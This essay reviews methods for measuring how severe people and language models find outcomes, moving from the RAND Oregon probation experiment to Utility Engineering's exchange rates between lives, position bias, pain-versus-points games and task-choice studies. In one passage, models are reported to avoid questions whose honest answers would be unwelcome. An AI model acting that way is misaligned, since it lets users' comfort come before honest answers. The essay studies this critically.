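Choices depend on severity, but also on probability, habit and the available options. Someone who thinks jail is ten times as bad as a curfew can sensibly prefer a 1% chance of jail to a certain curfew, because that chance is on average only a tenth as bad as the curfew. Petersilia, in *When Probation Becomes More Dreaded Than Prison*, pointed out that 80% of American prisoners had been in prison or jail before, and inferred that they still thought the benefits of crime outweighed the drawbacks of being locked up. The figure is weak evidence of how bad they found prison, because many probably expected not to get caught, and a count of prisoners leaves out everyone whose first sentence put them off crime.

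To show clearly that severity ratings fail to predict choices, a researcher needs the same person to rate the harms and to choose between options that differ only in the harm, with both outcomes certain. If someone rates jail as worse than a curfew but gives up ten points to avoid the curfew and only five to avoid jail, their ratings and choices conflict. Rating jail as four times as bad but giving up only twice as many points to avoid it isn't a clear conflict, because the person may not value every point equally.

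### Prison or supervision in Oregon

In 1987 and 1988, RAND, a research organisation, ran an experiment in Marion County, Oregon, that randomly assigned people facing prison for non-violent crimes to either prison or intensive supervision. The local judges insisted that only willing offenders take part. According to *Diverting Prisoners to Intensive Probation* (Petersilia and Turner, 1990), 8 of the 36 eligible offenders (22%) refused, choosing certain imprisonment over an even chance of staying out of prison.

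Petersilia's article, published six months before that evaluation, put the share at about a third, a figure that Petersilia and Deschenes later repeated. The evaluation's count is more reliable because it accounts for every offender at each stage of selection.

The eight men and women who refused supervision didn't necessarily consider a month of it worse than a month in prison. As Petersilia described the options, supervision lasted two years, with several visits a week, drug tests and unannounced searches. A prison sentence of two to four years meant only three to six months in prison, followed by two years of routine parole. These two sentences had similar severity scores in New Jersey, so even someone who shared the public's view might have found the choice difficult.

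Supervision also carried a high risk of prison. Petersilia and Turner followed 12 people in each group for a year, and half of those under supervision went to prison for breaking its rules. The supervised group spent an average of 4.7 months locked up, only two months less than the prison group's 6.7. Nobody interviewed the eight who refused. They may have hated the idea of supervision, expected to fail at it, or wanted to get their sentence over with.

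The rankings by prisoners in Minnesota can be roughly compared with the real choices of offenders in Oregon. On average, the Minnesota prisoners judged six months in jail slightly less severe than one year of intensive supervision. Most of them would therefore probably have called two years of supervision harsher than six months behind bars, yet 28 of the 36 offenders in Oregon accepted the chance of supervision.

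This isn't a clear failure either. The two groups were different people, and the prison option in Oregon included parole. The evaluation also describes a milder programme than Petersilia's article does, with offenders able to move to ordinary probation after six months. It would have been better to ask each offender to rank the two sentences before offering them the choice.

### Inferring a model's preferences

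Language models cannot serve prison sentences, so most researchers ask them to choose between descriptions of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed the model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". For most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times and used both orders of the options.

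They then fitted a Thurstone model that gave each outcome its own average and its own spread, as Thurstone had done when he checked his scale of offences. Mazeika and colleagues call the averages utilities, and they tested in several ways whether these described a coherent set of preferences:

- They looked for circular choices among random sets of three outcomes. The rate fell below 1% for the largest models, whereas tossing a coin would give 25%.
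- They used the fitted utilities to predict choices that they had left out, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.
- They compared the utility of a gamble with the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability. The two were closer in larger models.
- They asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

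The low rate of circular choices (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) is less impressive because the outcomes varied so much. Even a careless judge would rarely make such choices among an asteroid, a kayak and a fall in world poverty. A study of similar penalties would need to measure its own rate, which could be higher.

The open questions come closest to testing whether judgements predict choices, but a sizeable share of the answers remains unexplained. Marks and Vollberg got a weaker result for feelings, since their models' ratings did not reliably explain choices between gambles better than the sums of money did.

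### How an exchange rate is computed

Mazeika and colleagues also worked out how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. For each country, they obtained utilities for different numbers of lives, N, and fitted a curve:

U = a ln N + b

The slope, a, shows how much the number of lives matters, and b is the utility of a single life. Two outcomes are an even trade when their utilities are equal:

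a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ = a₂ ln N₂ + b₂

If both curves have the same slope, one life in the first country is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second. The slope therefore has a large effect. In this invented example, the utility of one life is always 1.15 higher in the first country than in the second:

| Slope of both curves | Lives in the second country that equal one in the first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
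| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 100 |

A modest preference between countries produces a very large exchange rate between their lives if the model's choices hardly depend on the number of lives. Mazeika and colleagues reported that, for GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and one atheist life was worth about ten Christian lives. These rates could reflect a strong preference between groups, a weak response to the number of lives, or both. Publishing the slope of that response alongside each rate would help readers tell which.

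Unlike the costs in UtilityBench, the exchange rate would stay the same if a model's choices became twice as noisy, because the gap between the countries and the slopes would both halve.

When the slopes differ, however, the exchange rate changes with the number of lives. If the first country's slope is 0.5 and the second's is 0.4, one life in the first country equals 18 in the second, but a thousand lives in the first equal about 100,000 in the second, or 100 each. If the questions never mentioned more than 10,000 lives, the 100,000 figure would depend entirely on the curve continuing in the same way beyond the data.

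Mazeika and colleagues excluded any good whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. A curve at that limit still has a typical error of about 0.22 units of utility. With a slope of 0.5, an error of that size changes the matching number of lives by a factor of 1.6.

Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. They treat the choices as revealing values that the direct answer hides. But the choices and the direct answer are both responses to hypothetical questions, and they classify their own method as mainly one of stated preferences. Neither response shows what the model would do if it had to allocate medicine between two countries. The exchange rates also aren't severity ratings, because preferring one outcome to another doesn't imply that a death is worse for the person who dies.

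### Wording, order and indifference

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether changing the questions affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed them after long stretches of code. The utilities remained highly correlated throughout.

This is good evidence that the broad order is stable, but exchange rates depend on small differences in utility. The utilities ran from about −3 to 3. In the example with a slope of 0.5, reducing the gap between the countries from 1.15 to 0.55 would cut the exchange rate from 10 to 3. A few shifts of that size would barely affect a correlation across hundreds of outcomes.

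Position bias raises a similar problem. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever order the options were in, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when they have to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and it improved predictions of choices not used in the fit.

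But averaging would also improve the predictions if the bias were hiding weak preferences. Suppose a model would choose one outcome 62% of the time without position bias (log-odds of 0.5), but its bias adds 5 to the log-odds in one order and subtracts 5 in the other. It would choose that outcome 99.6% of the time in the first order and 1.1% in the second. The average is 50.3%, which looks like indifference.

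The order in which options are presented has also affected estimates of exchange rates in money. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated willingness to pay from models' choices, then repeated the experiment with the two options swapped. All the models analysed showed some order bias, and in smaller language models it was so strong that the researchers could not fit their statistical model.

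Researchers can also let models decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added the answers "equal preference" and "depends" to questions for 24 models. When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. In detailed scenarios, some small Mistral models gave neutral answers almost every time, while the Llama models mostly chose a side.

Forced choices can therefore make a model look more decided than it is. But "depends" isn't the same as indifference, because someone who says it depends whether a curfew is worse than a fine may have a firm view once they know the hours and the amount. The researchers also dropped neutral answers to build their rankings, so the rankings reflect only the questions on which the model picked a side. Anyone reporting an exchange rate from forced choices should check how often the model gives a neutral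 answer when it has that option.

### Trading points against pain

Another approach is to give the model a goal and attach a penalty to achieving it. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), models played a simple game in which the goal was to earn as many points as possible. The prompt stated either that the highest-scoring option came with pain or that a lower-scoring option came with pleasure, and the researchers varied the intensity of the pain or pleasure.

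In at least one version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each switched from mostly choosing points to mostly avoiding pain or gaining pleasure once the pain or pleasure became intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity, but tended to choose points over pleasure however intense the pleasure was.

Researchers could use a switching point to measure severity. If a model gives up two points to avoid pain of intensity 4 but not pain of intensity 3, two points are worth roughly that much pain, and repeating the test with different numbers of points would produce a scale. If a model always avoids pain, the researcher learns only that any pain outweighs the points on offer. Offering more points might solve this problem, which also arises when a paired comparison is unanimous.

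The game tests whether models respond to the stated size of a penalty, which is a useful form of consistency. But both the pain and any benefit from the points exist only in the prompt. These models are also at least two years old, so their switching points are mainly of historical interest. A later study by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck used penalties aimed at the model itself, such as shutting it down for earning the maximum number of points.

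### Choosing a task and then doing it

Some comparisons of stated and "revealed" preferences have used hypothetical questions for both. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models endorse in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios. For example, a model might say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, and then decide what to do when told that it controls a runaway trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the second question is also hypothetical, because the model has no reason to think there is a trolley. The comparison can show whether a model applies its principles consistently, but not whether it acts on them.

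Wang and colleagues instead made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter version of a task and one twice as long, such as 80 or 160 items. Three types of task were tedious (converting temperatures, converting Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models generally chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones.

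The difference was larger in more capable models. This trend was weakest without the Gemini models, with a correlation of 0.49 (p = 0.05).

Models also chose between questions to answer, and strongly avoided those whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The fitted scale implies that, with other features held constant, a model would choose a question without this feature over one with it about 86% of the time. Several models had large position biases, which the researchers corrected for.

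It is less clear whether these results show that models find tedious work burdensome. The researchers decided which tasks were tedious, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model's own judgement of tedium predicts what it picks. The chance of failure could also affect its choice. A list of 160 words is harder to sort without a mistake than a list of 80, so a model trained to be accurate might choose the shorter list. A metaphor has no single right answer. Asking each model to rate the burden of every task beforehand, and measuring its error rate, would help separate these explanations.

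Wang and colleagues have the model do the task it chooses, and compare this design to economic experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose honestly. The comparison holds only if a longer task is worse for the model, which the design can't guarantee. A person who agrees to sort 160 words loses part of an afternoon. If a model loses nothing by producing more text, its choice may have no more at stake than an answer to a survey.

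Other studies that Wang and colleagues review suggest that stated values predict behaviour poorly. Shen, Clark and Mitra found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. Huang and colleagues found that different models report nearly identical values but often don't behave accordingly. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect from using models' preferences as incentives for better work. In UtilityBench, telling models to weigh the consequences of mistakes brought inconsistent gains.

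Restrictions on the model itself would allow a more direct test of severity. A researcher could ask a model whether losing web access or having half as many steps would be worse during a research task, and by how much. The model would then choose one restriction and work under it. The researcher would also have to measure how much each restriction lowers the model's success rate, since a model could avoid the one that lowers it more just because it was trained to finish tasks.

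### Why consistent choices don't show feeling

A model could pass all these tests without feeling anything. Models learn from text in which people avoid pain, prison and boredom, so a model that only reproduces those patterns would make many of the same choices. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets them study choices without deciding whether models are conscious.

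*Utility Engineering* contains evidence that coherent preferences can come from playing a role. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The model is unlikely to have taken on each politician's feelings.

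Training can also change a model's preferences. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. This change in its choices doesn't show whether the model had any feelings.

Choices that conflict with a model's severity ratings wouldn't show that it feels nothing, either, since people often choose things they have rated as worse and still suffer from them.
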